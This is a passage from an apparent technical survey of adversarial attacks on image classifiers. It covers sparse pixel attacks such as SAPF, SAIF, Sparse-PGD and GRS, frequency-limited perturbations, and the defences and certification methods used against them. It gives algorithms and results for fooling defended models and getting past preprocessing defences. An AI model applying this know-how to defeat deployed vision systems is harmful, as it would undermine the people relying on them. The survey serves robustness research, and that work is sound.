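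They recommended that researchers use human studies alongside the measures until better measures exist. They also mentioned the ABX test, which checks whether people can tell two images apart. It is a stricter test of invisibility than labelling. A viewer sees the clean image, the attacked image and a third that is a copy of one of them, and says which one the third matches. If the difference is invisible, viewers will be right about half the time.

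## Sparse attacks and separate variables for magnitude and position, from 2016

Visibility weights penalize changes more in some places than in others, but still allow every pixel to change. A sparse attack changes only some of the image's values. This requires choosing which values to change and by how much, and most early sparse attacks handled these two choices separately.

### How the first sparse attacks chose their pixels

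Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues ranked the input values with a saliency map in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). Their attack, JSMA, computes the derivative of every output with respect to every input value. A value ranks high if changing it raises the target class's output and lowers the others. The attack changes the top-ranked values, recomputes the map and repeats. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack instead starts with an ℓ2 perturbation of the whole image, freezes the pixels that contribute least, and attacks again with those that remain.

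*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) limited the attack to a single pixel. As the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes it, each candidate change is a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's coordinates and three for its colour. The search starts with 400 candidates, combines them into new ones and keeps those that work better. It needs only the model's output probabilities. The attack could move 68.36% of CIFAR-10 test images and 16.04% of ImageNet test images to at least one wrong class.

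Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard introduced the SparseFool attack in *SparseFool* (2018). It treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat and solves an ℓ1 problem to cross it. In tests reported in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), its perturbations on MNIST were 2.9 times sparser than JSMA's. On ImageNet, SparseFool changed 0.21% of the pixels on average and took about seven seconds per image. Changing the same number of values at random fooled the networks far less often, so the choice of position mattered.

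Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced StrAttack, which changes groups of neighbouring pixels instead of isolated ones. They argued that grouped changes are easier to interpret because they show which regions a classifier depends on.

### Why a count is hard to optimise and does not hide the change

The ℓ0 count gives an optimiser no useful gradient. Increasing a change from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves the count the same, while altering a previously unchanged value by 0.001 raises the count by one. Trying every combination of pixels is infeasible, since there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 pixels from a 32 × 32 image. The set of perturbations within an ℓ0 limit is also not convex. For example, the average of two one-pixel perturbations at different places changes two pixels, which exceeds a limit of one.

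Many attacks therefore penalise the ℓ1 norm, which is convex and tends to push small changes to zero but does not guarantee a sparse result. When *AutoAdversary* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) added an ℓ1 penalty on the perturbation to an ordinary attack on CIFAR-10, the attack still changed 79% of the values.

Limiting only the number of changed values also does not restrict the size of each change. To have the same total effect on the model's output, an attack that changes half as many equally useful values must change each one twice as much. Li, Liu and colleagues show a photograph in which only 0.15% of the values changed, by up to half the brightness range, and the altered points are easy to see. Changing more pixels does not always make an attack less visible. In SparseFool's examples, very sparse noise was negligible or invisible, but it could become quite noticeable as the number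 of changed pixels grew.

In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Croce and Hein limited both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change. Their size caps allow changes only where the image varies strongly, and exclude horizontal and vertical edges, which would count as texture under a plain variance weight. They also adapted PGD to these limits by clipping every value after each gradient step and then keeping the changes at only k pixels.

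*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) first picks candidate positions by gradient, using a distortion map from a generative adversarial network to avoid places where changes would be visible. It then drops the positions that turn out to matter little.

### SAPF: one variable for magnitude and one for position

In 2020, Fan, Wu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, put both decisions into a single optimisation problem. Their attack, SAPF, writes the perturbation as

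$$\delta = p \odot G, \qquad G \in \{0,1\}^N$$

where p holds the magnitudes, G holds the positions and ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. (The original notation is δ ⊙ G, with δ for the magnitudes alone.) N counts colour values rather than pixels. For a target class t, the attack solves

$$\min_{p,\,G}\; \lVert p \odot G \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, L\big(f(x + p \odot G),\, t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \textstyle\sum_i G_i = k$$

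The first term keeps the perturbation short, the second pushes the model towards the target, and the constraint puts exactly k ones in G.

The magnitudes are continuous but the positions are not, and gradient descent cannot jump from 0 to 1. Fan and colleagues borrowed a way round this from integer programming. They replaced the binary set with the points that lie both in a box and on a sphere:

$$G \in \{0,1\}^N \iff G \in [0,1]^N \;\text{ and }\; \lVert G - \tfrac12 \rVert_2^2 = \tfrac N4$$

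With two values, the box is a unit square and the sphere is a circle around the square's centre (½, ½), with a squared radius of ½. The corner (1, 0) is at a squared distance of ¼ + ¼ = ½ from the centre, so it lies on the circle, as do the other three corners. Every other point of the square lies inside the circle. For example, (1, ½) is at a squared distance of only ¼. So only the four corners satisfy both conditions, and requiring the entries to sum to 1 leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1).

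The algorithm keeps two copies of G, called Y₁ and Y₂, and makes all three agree gradually. This is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM):

1. Start with every entry of G at 1 and every entry of p at 0, so that each value has the same chance of selection.
2. Hold G fixed and improve p by gradient descent, as in an ordinary ℓ2 attack.
3. Hold p fixed. Move Y₁ to the nearest point in the box and Y₂ to the nearest point on the sphere:

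$$Y_1 = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(G + \tfrac{Z_1}{\rho_1}\big), \qquad Y_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\sqrt N}{2}\,\frac{a-\frac12}{\lVert a-\frac12\rVert_2}, \quad a = G + \tfrac{Z_2}{\rho_2}$$

4. Improve G by gradient descent on the attack's objective plus penalties for differing from Y₁, from Y₂ and from a sum of k.
5. Update the multipliers Z, which accumulate the remaining disagreement, and raise the penalty weights ρ by 1%. Repeat steps 3 to 5, and then return to step 2.

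Gradient descent solves steps 2 and 4 only approximately, so the usual convergence results do not apply and the algorithm may not converge. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the algorithm always converged in their experiments.

### A four-value example

Suppose an image has four values, the model is linear with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the attack succeeds if it raises the output by 1. With k = 2, SAPF has to find the best pair of values to change, which is G = (1, 1, 0, 0). The shortest successful perturbation for that pair is (0.16, 0.12, 0, 0), since 4 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.12 = 1, and its ℓ2 length is 0.20. For the worst pair, G = (0, 0, 1, 1), the shortest is (0, 0, 0.4, 0.2), with a length of 0.45.

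Partway through, G might be (0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2). With the multipliers at zero, projecting G onto the box doesn't change it, but the nearest point on the sphere is about (1.15, 0.99, 0.18, 0.01). The sphere pulls large entries up and small ones down, while the box keeps them between 0 and 1. The entries sum to 2.2, so the penalty on the sum pushes all four down slightly. The attack's gradient raises the entries whose current changes help the attack most.

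The best choice for each k shows what happens as the attack becomes less sparse.

| k | Shortest successful perturbation | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.250, 0, 0, 0) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | (0.160, 0.120, 0, 0) | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 3 | (0.138, 0.103, 0.069, 0) | 0.310 | 0.186 | 0.138 |
| 4 | (0.133, 0.100, 0.067, 0.033) | 0.333 | 0.183 | 0.133 |

Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks when they varied k from 20 to 500 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 50,000 on ImageNet. As k grew, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ fell and ℓ1 rose, so whether a sparser perturbation is smaller depends on the norm. Each added value allows smaller changes to the others, but it is less effective than those already chosen, so the total change increases.

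### How sparse the results were

For CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues attacked 1,000 images towards each of the nine wrong classes. For ImageNet, they attacked the classifier Inception-v3 using 100 images and nine random targets per image. All three attacks in the table succeeded every time, and the figures are averages over all targets.

| Dataset | Attack | Values changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
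| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 | 603 | 13.07 | 0.805 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack | 543 | 9.49 | 0.524 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAPF | 539 | 8.51 | 0.435 | 0.064 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 | 70,885 | 199.2 | 1.117 | 0.058 |
| ImageNet | StrAttack | 58,581 | 127.6 | 0.974 | 0.081 |
| ImageNet | SAPF | 56,218 | 112.2 | 0.719 | 0.037 |

SAPF has the lowest figure in every column, but it still changed about 21% of the 268,203 values (299 × 299 × 3) in an Inception-v3 input. Dividing ℓ1 by the number of changed values gives an average change of 0.002, or half a brightness step, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round many of these changes away.

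The column of counts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because SAPF's low count was partly a choice. Fan and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack first and used its count as the reference for setting k in the others, which makes the other norms easier to compare. An attack on this network didn't need to change so many values, either. In Li, Liu and colleagues' tests, Carlini and Wagner's attack also succeeded every time against an Inception-v3 while changing only 5,697 values.

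SAPF's advantage shrank at tighter limits. On another CIFAR-10 network, with about 320 values changed, Li, Liu and colleagues measured an ℓ2 length of 0.523 for SAPF and 0.542 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. With about 135 values changed, SAPF's perturbation was the longer one, at 0.718 compared with 0.691. SAPF had the larger maximum change in both tests.

SAPF's ImageNet results have been hard to reproduce. Li, Liu and colleagues could not get the official code to converge on ImageNet, and Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues report in *SAIF* (2022) that SAPF failed at every limit they tried, from 10 to 5,000 values. The missing convergence guarantee may therefore matter in practice. The method is also slow. Fan and colleagues measured about 19 minutes for one ImageNet image, compared with just over five for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

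SAPF did better on a CIFAR-10 network that had gone through ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it again succeeded on every image that the network classified correctly, 752 in all, with 563 changed values and an ℓ2 length of 2.03. Carlini and Wagner's attack also always succeeded but needed a length of 4.75, while StrAttack succeeded on only 51.7% of the images. The training did make SAPF's attack more visible, raising its largest change from an average of 16 brightness steps on the ordinary network to about 98 (0.384).

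### Grouped and visibility-weighted versions

Once position has its own variable, an attacker can add rules about position without touching the magnitudes. The grouped version of SAPF divides the image into regions and adds the penalty

$$\lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert G^{(i)} \rVert_2$$

where G⁽ⁱ⁾ is the part of G in region i. Four ones in the same region add √4 = 2 to the sum, while one in each of four regions adds 4, so clustering is cheaper. With 350 regions and the same k, the changes in Fan and colleagues' examples gathered around the main object. The perturbations also got larger, because the attack could no longer use the most effective values wherever they were.

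The other version multiplies each change by a visibility weight before measuring its length. Fan and colleagues tried equal weights, the local-variance weight of Luo, Liu and colleagues, and a variant that also raises the weight in dark areas. On a photograph of a conch, equal weights put some of the largest changes on the plain background. The variance weight moved them onto the textured shell, and the third weight left hardly any on dark, smooth background. This comparison covers only one photograph and includes no visibility measurements or tests with viewers.

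Fan and colleagues considered the factorisation their most valuable contribution. They noted that a linear constraint on G could forbid changes in a region, or require more changes in the background than in the foreground, but they left these ideas for future work. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) develops the grouped version with a smooth approximation of ℓ0. Its attack can select single values, whole pixels or overlapping groups. Unlike SAPF, it is guaranteed to converge to a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer improve the objective, though this may not be the best solution.

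### Adding a cap on magnitude

SAPF discourages large changes but does not forbid them. Imtiaz and colleagues added an ℓ∞ cap and relaxed the mask, so that its entries may take any value from 0 to 1:

$$\max_{s,\,p}\; L\big(f(x + s \odot p),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert s \rVert_1 \le k, \;\; s \in [0,1]^N, \;\; \lVert p \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The attack solves this problem with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which needs no clipping. At each step, the algorithm finds the k mask entries with the most helpful gradients and forms a target mask with ones there and zeros elsewhere. The target for each magnitude is +ε or −ε, depending on the sign of its gradient. The algorithm then moves the mask and the magnitudes part of the way to their targets. An average of permitted points is also permitted, so the result always stays within the limits.

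The relaxation blurs the separation of magnitude and position that SAPF introduced, because the mask now sets part of the magnitude. A half-open position with a change of 0.2 has the same effect as an open one with a change of 0.1. A mask of (½, ½, ½, ½) also satisfies a limit of 2 but changes all four values. Imtiaz and colleagues nevertheless report success only for perturbations that change at most k values. These are their untargeted results on Inception-v3, with ε in brightness steps.

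| ε | k | SAIF | GreedyFool | SparseFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 100 | 100% | 35.3% | 32.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 90.0% | 23.2% | 27.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 0% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 89.0% | 40.5% | 38.9% |

SAIF is far ahead except when the limits on both count and magnitude are very tight. Imtiaz and colleagues judged how visible its changes were from example images and noticed faint marks on plain surfaces such as a beige sofa. They also scored how well each mask overlaps the box around the object, and SAIF got 0.126 while SparseFool got 0.006. The score divides the overlap by the combined area of the mask and the box. A mask of 2,000 values entirely inside a box of 50,000 would score only 0.04, so the score does not measure the share of the changes that fall on the object.

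In AutoAdversary, Li, Liu and colleagues let a neural network H produce the mask from the perturbation:

$$m = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\alpha \cdot H(p)\big)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The attack trains H and the magnitudes p together while raising α, so that mask entries start near 0.5 and end close to 0 or 1. A penalty on the mask's sum reduces the number of positions changed, and PGD-style clipping keeps every change within ε. With a cap of 8/255, the attack always reached its target class while changing 320 values on CIFAR-10 and 5,592 on ImageNet. GreedyFool also always succeeded under this cap, but it changed 486 and 12,455 values, respectively.

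Under such a cap, PGD is selective about which values it changes, but it again changes each one by nearly the full limit. If all 320 values changed by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 length would be 0.561, and the measured average was 0.532. On ImageNet, the corresponding maximum is 2.35 and the average was 2.22. Capping the largest change also made the ImageNet perturbation longer overall. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed about as many values with an ℓ2 length of only 1.26, though its largest change was more than twice as big.

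He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, trained a generator that produces magnitudes and positions for a new image in one pass. They wanted the perturbations to transfer to other models. In Imtiaz and colleagues' white-box tests, with no effective cap on magnitude, the generator's targeted success rate was 1% with 200 changed values and 100% with 2,000. The generator took 1.8 seconds per image, but training it took more than seven days on one GPU, and the attacker has to repeat the training for each model, cap and target class.

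### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, wanted a sparse attack fast enough for adversarial training, which has to attack every batch of images. They returned to a strictly binary mask and limited the number of pixels rather than colour values. Behind the mask m is an array m̃ of continuous scores, one per pixel. Each iteration does the following:

1. Move each magnitude by a fixed step in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip so that the image stays valid.
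2. Move the scores m̃ along their gradient, scaled to a fixed length.
3. Set the mask to 1 at the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 elsewhere.
4. If the mask has not changed for three iterations and the attack has not succeeded, draw new random scores.

Selecting the top k has no useful derivative, so the attack leaves it out when computing the gradient of the scores. The attack can update the magnitudes with a projected gradient, which changes only the k selected pixels, or an unprojected one, which changes every pixel's magnitudes so that a pixel already has a useful colour if the mask later selects it. Neither worked better on every model, so Zhong and Liu run both. They add Sparse-RS, a black-box random search that swaps a few pixels at a time and keeps a swap only if it helps. The combination, called sparse-AutoAttack, counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds.

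The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels to any colour. The Sparse-PGD column shows the stronger of its two versions.

| Training of the model | Clean images | SAIF | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 84.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
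| Against ℓ1 attacks | 80.7% | 55.6% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Against Croce and Hein's sparse PGD | 77.5% | 47.9% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Against Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5% | 76.6% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Against Sparse-PGD, TRADES version (sTRADES) | 89.8% | 84.9% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions on attacked ones. The models in the last two rows were trained with 20 attack steps and a larger limit of 120 pixels.

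On the ℓ∞-trained model, SAIF left 42.7% of the images unbroken, while Sparse-PGD left 9.1%. SAIF was much stronger in its own paper's tests, probably largely because the networks there had no adversarial training. Training against a weak sparse attack gave almost no protection, while training against Sparse-PGD gave a lot. But the last two rows also show that testing with Sparse-PGD alone can overstate robustness. It gives 82% robustness for sTRADES, and a random search that uses no gradients lowers that to 62%.

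Even that protection depends on how the pixels are arranged. For sTRADES, robust accuracy was 61.7% against changes to 20 scattered pixels but 26.7% against changes to a single 5 × 5 square, which has only five more pixels. Training on such squares raised robust accuracy against them to 55.9%.

In another test, Zhong and Liu fixed the shape of the mask, let the attack choose where to place it, and capped the magnitude. The model was an ordinary ImageNet classifier for 100 classes, with 83% accuracy on clean images. A disc of 208 pixels reduced accuracy to 44.2% with a cap of 8/255 and to 8.8% with a cap of 64/255. A letter "A" of 1,747 pixels reduced it to 2.0% with the 8/255 cap, so a larger area can make up for a tighter cap.

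### Cheaper training, and wrong positions

Running twenty attack steps on every batch makes training slow. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried a single step, but the model's robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack fell from 36.2% to zero because it was robust only to the weak attack used in training.

The same failure happens in ℓ∞ training, usually because one-step attacks use the wrong magnitudes. Zhong and colleagues tested whether magnitude was the cause here too by scaling the one-step perturbation down. Accuracy was 77.5% without the perturbation, 69.1% at a fifth of its strength and 90.4% at full strength. No magnitude at those positions reduced accuracy much, yet sparse-AutoAttack made the model misclassify every image by changing other pixels. Training had failed because of where the perturbations fell,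 so the standard remedies, which adjust magnitudes, did not work.

Their own remedy smooths the training loss by replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones, mixing in the loss on clean images and adding random noise to the training data. One-step training then reached 63.0% robust accuracy in 50 minutes. The original 20-step sTRADES had reached 61.7% in five and a half hours, and similar additions raised its accuracy to 65.5%.

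### When the gradient points to the wrong pixels

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) explains why a random search can beat a gradient attack here. The gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but a sparse attack may move a pixel from black to white. If g_i is the gradient at pixel i, v the change in its colour and Δm the true change in the model's margin (its score for the true label minus the best rival score), then

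$$\lvert \Delta m - \langle g_i, v \rangle \rvert \le \tfrac12 \lambda_i C$$

where C is the number of colour channels and λ_i measures how quickly the gradient itself can change. The bound comes from the squared size of v. With a cap of 8/255, it would be about a thousand times smaller, while the predicted effect would shrink only about 32-fold. The gradient is therefore a much better guide for small changes than for whole-pixel ones.

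Measurements on real models are consistent with this. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On the two models trained against Sparse-PGD, it was negative, at −0.29 for sAT and −0.13 for sTRADES. Sparse-PGD accepts every step, so on these models it acts on misleading predictions.

The paper's attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient only to suggest changes. It keeps k pixels changed and repeatedly proposes replacing some of them. The gradient's sign sets the colour of each new pixel, and its size affects how likely each pixel is to be proposed. GRS then runs the model on the result and accepts the swap only if the margin falls. Against sTRADES, GRS failed on 58.0% of 2,000 test images, compared with 61.3% for sparse-AutoAttack and 80.5% for the better version of Sparse-PGD. When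 GRS accepted every proposal, it failed on 87.2%.

GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in eight of 18 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In nine of the other ten, it was either stronger or within a point of sparse-AutoAttack. sTRADES is therefore robust, but somewhat less so than first reported, and every such robustness figure is an upper limit that a better search may lower.

GRS needs gradients, which many attackers do not have. *SegPAR* (2026) presents a sparse attack on segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. The attack needs only the model's decisions.

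### Detecting sparse changes and proving robustness

A statistical test can detect attacks that change only a few pixels. The detector in *USAD* (2026) had a detection power of 1.000 against Sparse-PGD in nearly every setting, with 10 to 100 changed pixels. Sparse-PGD normally does not cap the magnitude of its changes, which may make its images easier to detect.

Other researchers try to prove that no sparse attack can succeed on a given image. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes one family of defences that classifies many copies of the image, each with random parts removed, and takes a majority vote. A few altered pixels can affect only some of the copies. The paper's own method belongs to a second family, which checks the network directly using branch and bound, a systematic way of dividing up the possible combinations of pixels. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$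 Attacks* (2025) handles the non-convexity by using the smallest convex set that contains every permitted image. That set also includes images that no few-pixel attack could produce, so any proof over it is valid, but the method may fail to find a proof for some images that are in fact robust.

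## Limits set in frequency space, from 2018

Sparse attacks change only selected pixels. From 2018, other researchers instead began to limit attacks to coarse patterns, such as a slow drift from light to dark across the image, or to fine ones, such as values that alternate from pixel to pixel. Those who wanted attacks that need fewer queries or get past defences mostly chose coarse patterns, while those who wanted changes that people wouldn't notice mostly chose fine ones.

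### The cosine and wavelet transforms

A frequency transform rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. The sum has as many weights, called coefficients, as the image has pixel values, and reversing the transform gives back the image exactly.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses waves as its patterns. For one colour channel X of a d × d image, the coefficient of the wave with frequency u down the image and v across it is

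$$V_{u,v}=k_u\,k_v\sum_{p,\,q}X_{p,q}\,\cos\frac{(2p+1)\,u\,\pi}{2d}\,\cos\frac{(2q+1)\,v\,\pi}{2d}$$

where p and q number the rows and columns from 0 to d − 1, k₀ is √(1/d) and every other k is √(2/d). The coefficient with both frequencies at zero is proportional to the average brightness, and higher frequencies mean finer waves.

JPEG compression relies on this transform. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes how JPEG splits each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, computes the 64 coefficients of each block and rounds them using a table of step sizes. The rounding preserves coarse waves and discards much of the fine detail, because people are less likely to notice its loss.

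A wavelet transform uses short patterns that each cover only a small patch. The simplest, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. If a and b are the top two values and c and d the bottom two, the four coefficients are

$$\text{coarse}=\tfrac{a+b+c+d}{2},\quad \text{left–right}=\tfrac{a-b+c-d}{2},\quad \text{top–bottom}=\tfrac{a+b-c-d}{2},\quad \text{diagonal}=\tfrac{a-b-c+d}{2}$$

The coarse coefficient is twice the block's average, and the other three hold the fine detail. Applying the transform again to the coarse coefficients separates out the next larger patterns.

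| | Add +2 to every pixel | Add +4, −4, −4, +4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the block's average | +2 | 0 |
| Coarse coefficient | +4 | 0 |
| Left–right and top–bottom coefficients | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal coefficient | 0 | +8 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ2 | 4 | 8 |

A limit on coarse change would forbid the uniform shift but allow the alternating pattern, even though the alternating pattern is twice as large in both norms. With this scaling, both transforms preserve a perturbation's ℓ2 norm but not its ℓ∞ norm.

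### Searching among coarse patterns

Black-box attacks that try random changes waste most of their queries, because few random changes to the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image bring a model closer to an error. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) shrinks the search by keeping only the lowest-frequency cosine coefficients of the perturbation and setting the rest to zero. For a d × d image, it keeps a corner of rd × rd coefficients in each colour channel, with r between 0 and 1. With r = 1/8, the search for a 224 × 224 image covers 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers, one sixty-fourth of the original.

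They first added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often ResNet-50 misclassified them. Noise limited to coarse patterns fooled the network more often than noise of the same length spread over the whole spectrum, and r = 1/8 worked best. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack inside the low-frequency corner to see whether the limit excluded good solutions.

| r | Numbers to search | Success rate | Mean squared change |
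|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no limit) | 150,528 | 100% | 0.000028 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.000069 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

At r = 1/8 the attack still always succeeded, though its perturbations were about 1.6 times as long.

The main tests used two existing black-box attacks, one of which, the boundary attack, needs only the model's top label. It starts from a noise image that the model misclassifies and moves towards the clean photograph in small random steps, keeping a step only if the model still makes an error. Guo and colleagues drew these steps from coarse patterns and let the attack pick r for each image. Among successful runs, the median number of queries to reach a mean squared change of 0.001 (an ℓ2 length of about 12.3) fell from 4,020 to 1,128.

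The frequency limit accounts for only part of that saving. Guo and colleagues also fixed one of the step sizes, which cut the queries per step from two to one. The second attack, NES, is a cleaner comparison. It estimates the gradient from the model's loss on many slightly altered copies of the image. Drawing the alterations from coarse patterns reduced the median number of queries for targeted attacks from 22,389 to 12,444.

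Coarse patterns also worked against two treatments that clean an image before it reaches the classifier: JPEG compression at quality 75, and rounding each colour value to three bits. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either. The version limited to coarse patterns reduced the mean squared change to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, and used no information about which treatment was applied.

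### Coarse patterns against defended models

Any smaller search space might have produced these gains, whichever patterns it contained. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by applying a mask of zeros and ones to the perturbation's cosine coefficients:

$$\delta_{\text{masked}}=\mathrm{IDCT}\big(m\odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big)$$

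IDCT is the inverse discrete cosine transform. Four masks each kept the same number of coefficients. One kept the lowest frequencies, one the highest, one a middle band and one a random selection. In one setting, each mask kept the equivalent of 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 coefficients, or 18.3%.

The attack was a variant of PGD with momentum, which carries part of earlier gradients into each new step. It ran on 1,000 images with ε = 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones. The models attacked were NasNet, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and an adversarially trained classifier, both alone and behind the image treatments from the four best defences in a 2017 competition. These treatments were a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of shifts and rotations, and a smoothing filter.

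The coarse mask beat the other three throughout, so the size of the search space was not the explanation. Whether it also beat an attack with no mask depended on the target:

- On NasNet, the coarse mask weakened the white-box attack, and it did not improve transfer between ordinary models.
- On the adversarially trained classifier, it helped when the unmasked attack had only one step or had to reach a chosen label. With ten untargeted steps, the unmasked attack already succeeded consistently.
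- Against the four treatments, the coarse attack won by large margins. It succeeded as often behind the winning team's denoiser as without it.

Overall, the defended models were about as vulnerable to coarse perturbations as the undefended one. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these defences had depended on perturbations being fine-grained.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, offer part of an explanation. They removed one frequency at a time from CIFAR-10 images and measured how much the score for the correct class changed. Ordinary networks relied considerably on medium-scale and fine patterns, while adversarially trained ones relied mainly on coarse patterns. An attack that corrupts fine detail does little harm to a network that makes little use of it, but this gives no protection against coarse changes.

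The result did not hold for small images. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, restricting the attack to the coarsest 16 × 16 of 32 × 32 coefficients reduced its success rate from 54.6% to 46.4%, and restricting it to 4 × 4 reduced the rate to 26.5%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such small images have too narrow a range of frequencies. But image size may not be the whole reason, because the defence also differed. Mądry and colleagues had trained their network on a many-step attack.

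Coarse perturbations were also easier to see. In the examples at ε = 16/255, the unmasked perturbations were hard to notice, while the coarse ones with 128 × 128 coefficients or fewer were perceptible. Even so, they did not change what the picture seemed to show. Sharma and colleagues based this on their own inspection rather than a test with viewers. The white-box perturbations that Guo and colleagues had called imperceptible were much smaller, with a typical change of about two brightness steps at r = 1/8.

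### Limits based on just-noticeable differences

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person can detect. Vision researchers have estimated it for each of the 64 cosine patterns in an 8 × 8 pixel block, originally so that image compression could discard details people wouldn't notice. In 2020, two groups used these estimates to limit adversarial perturbations.

Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, applied limits in frequency space to universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single array that an attacker adds to every image. The standard method, UAP, caps each value in the array at 10 brightness steps. Deng and Karam instead capped the coefficient of each cosine wave, with caps ranging from 6.3 for a fairly coarse wave to 68.8 for the finest. By itself, the coarse wave can change a pixel by at most 1.5 brightness steps,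 and the finest by at most 16.5.

They computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images and measured its fooling rate, the share of 50,000 validation images whose predicted label changed.

| Model | UAP | Middle frequencies only | Middle and high | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 55.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

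Perturbations limited to only coarse or only fine patterns did much worse than those in the middle band. Judging by example images, Deng and Karam found the middle-and-high version nearly imperceptible and the version with all frequencies about as visible as UAP. The middle-and-high version also transferred better than UAP. When made for ResNet-152, it changed an average of 75.0% of labels across five models, compared with 57.2% for UAP.

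However, their caps may simply have allowed larger perturbations. Each cap was twice the threshold given by their formula. If every coefficient reached its cap, the root-mean-square change would be about 23 brightness steps, or about 14 with the middle band alone, while UAP never exceeds 10. The actual perturbations were smaller because many of the finer coefficients stayed below their caps, but the comparison still does not hold size constant. The thresholds also assume a viewer 60 cm from a particular screen and do not depend on what each image shows.

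Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, computed thresholds for each image so they could include contrast masking. They made one version in pixel space and another with 8 × 8 cosine blocks, and added both to existing attacks. They generated the perturbations on Inception-v3 and tested whether they transferred to three ordinary models and three adversarially trained ones. Unusually for this field, they also had ten volunteers look at each attacked image beside the clean one for two seconds and rate it from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). These are the results for DIM, the strongest of the three attacks they modified.

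| Limit | Success, ordinary models | Success, adversarially trained models | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cap for every pixel (14 steps) | 66.9% | 32.1% | 2.15 |
| Pixel-space thresholds | 66.5% | 34.1% | 3.15 |
| Cosine thresholds | 55.2% | 45.8% | 3.58 |

The researchers tuned the strength of each version so that its average success over all six models was about 50%. At that success rate, cosine thresholds made the images look clearly better, and the other two attacks showed the same pattern. But a score of 3.58 lies between "acceptable" and "slight" distortion on the volunteers' scale, so they could still see the changes.

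It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the thresholds. The stated aim was to keep every coefficient within its threshold, but the algorithm has no clipping step. It multiplies each coefficient's gradient by the threshold and a strength factor, so the thresholds act as weights. The cosine version also uses the size of the gradient, while the other two use only its sign, and that difference alone could make a perturbation less visible.

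### AdvDrop and SSAH

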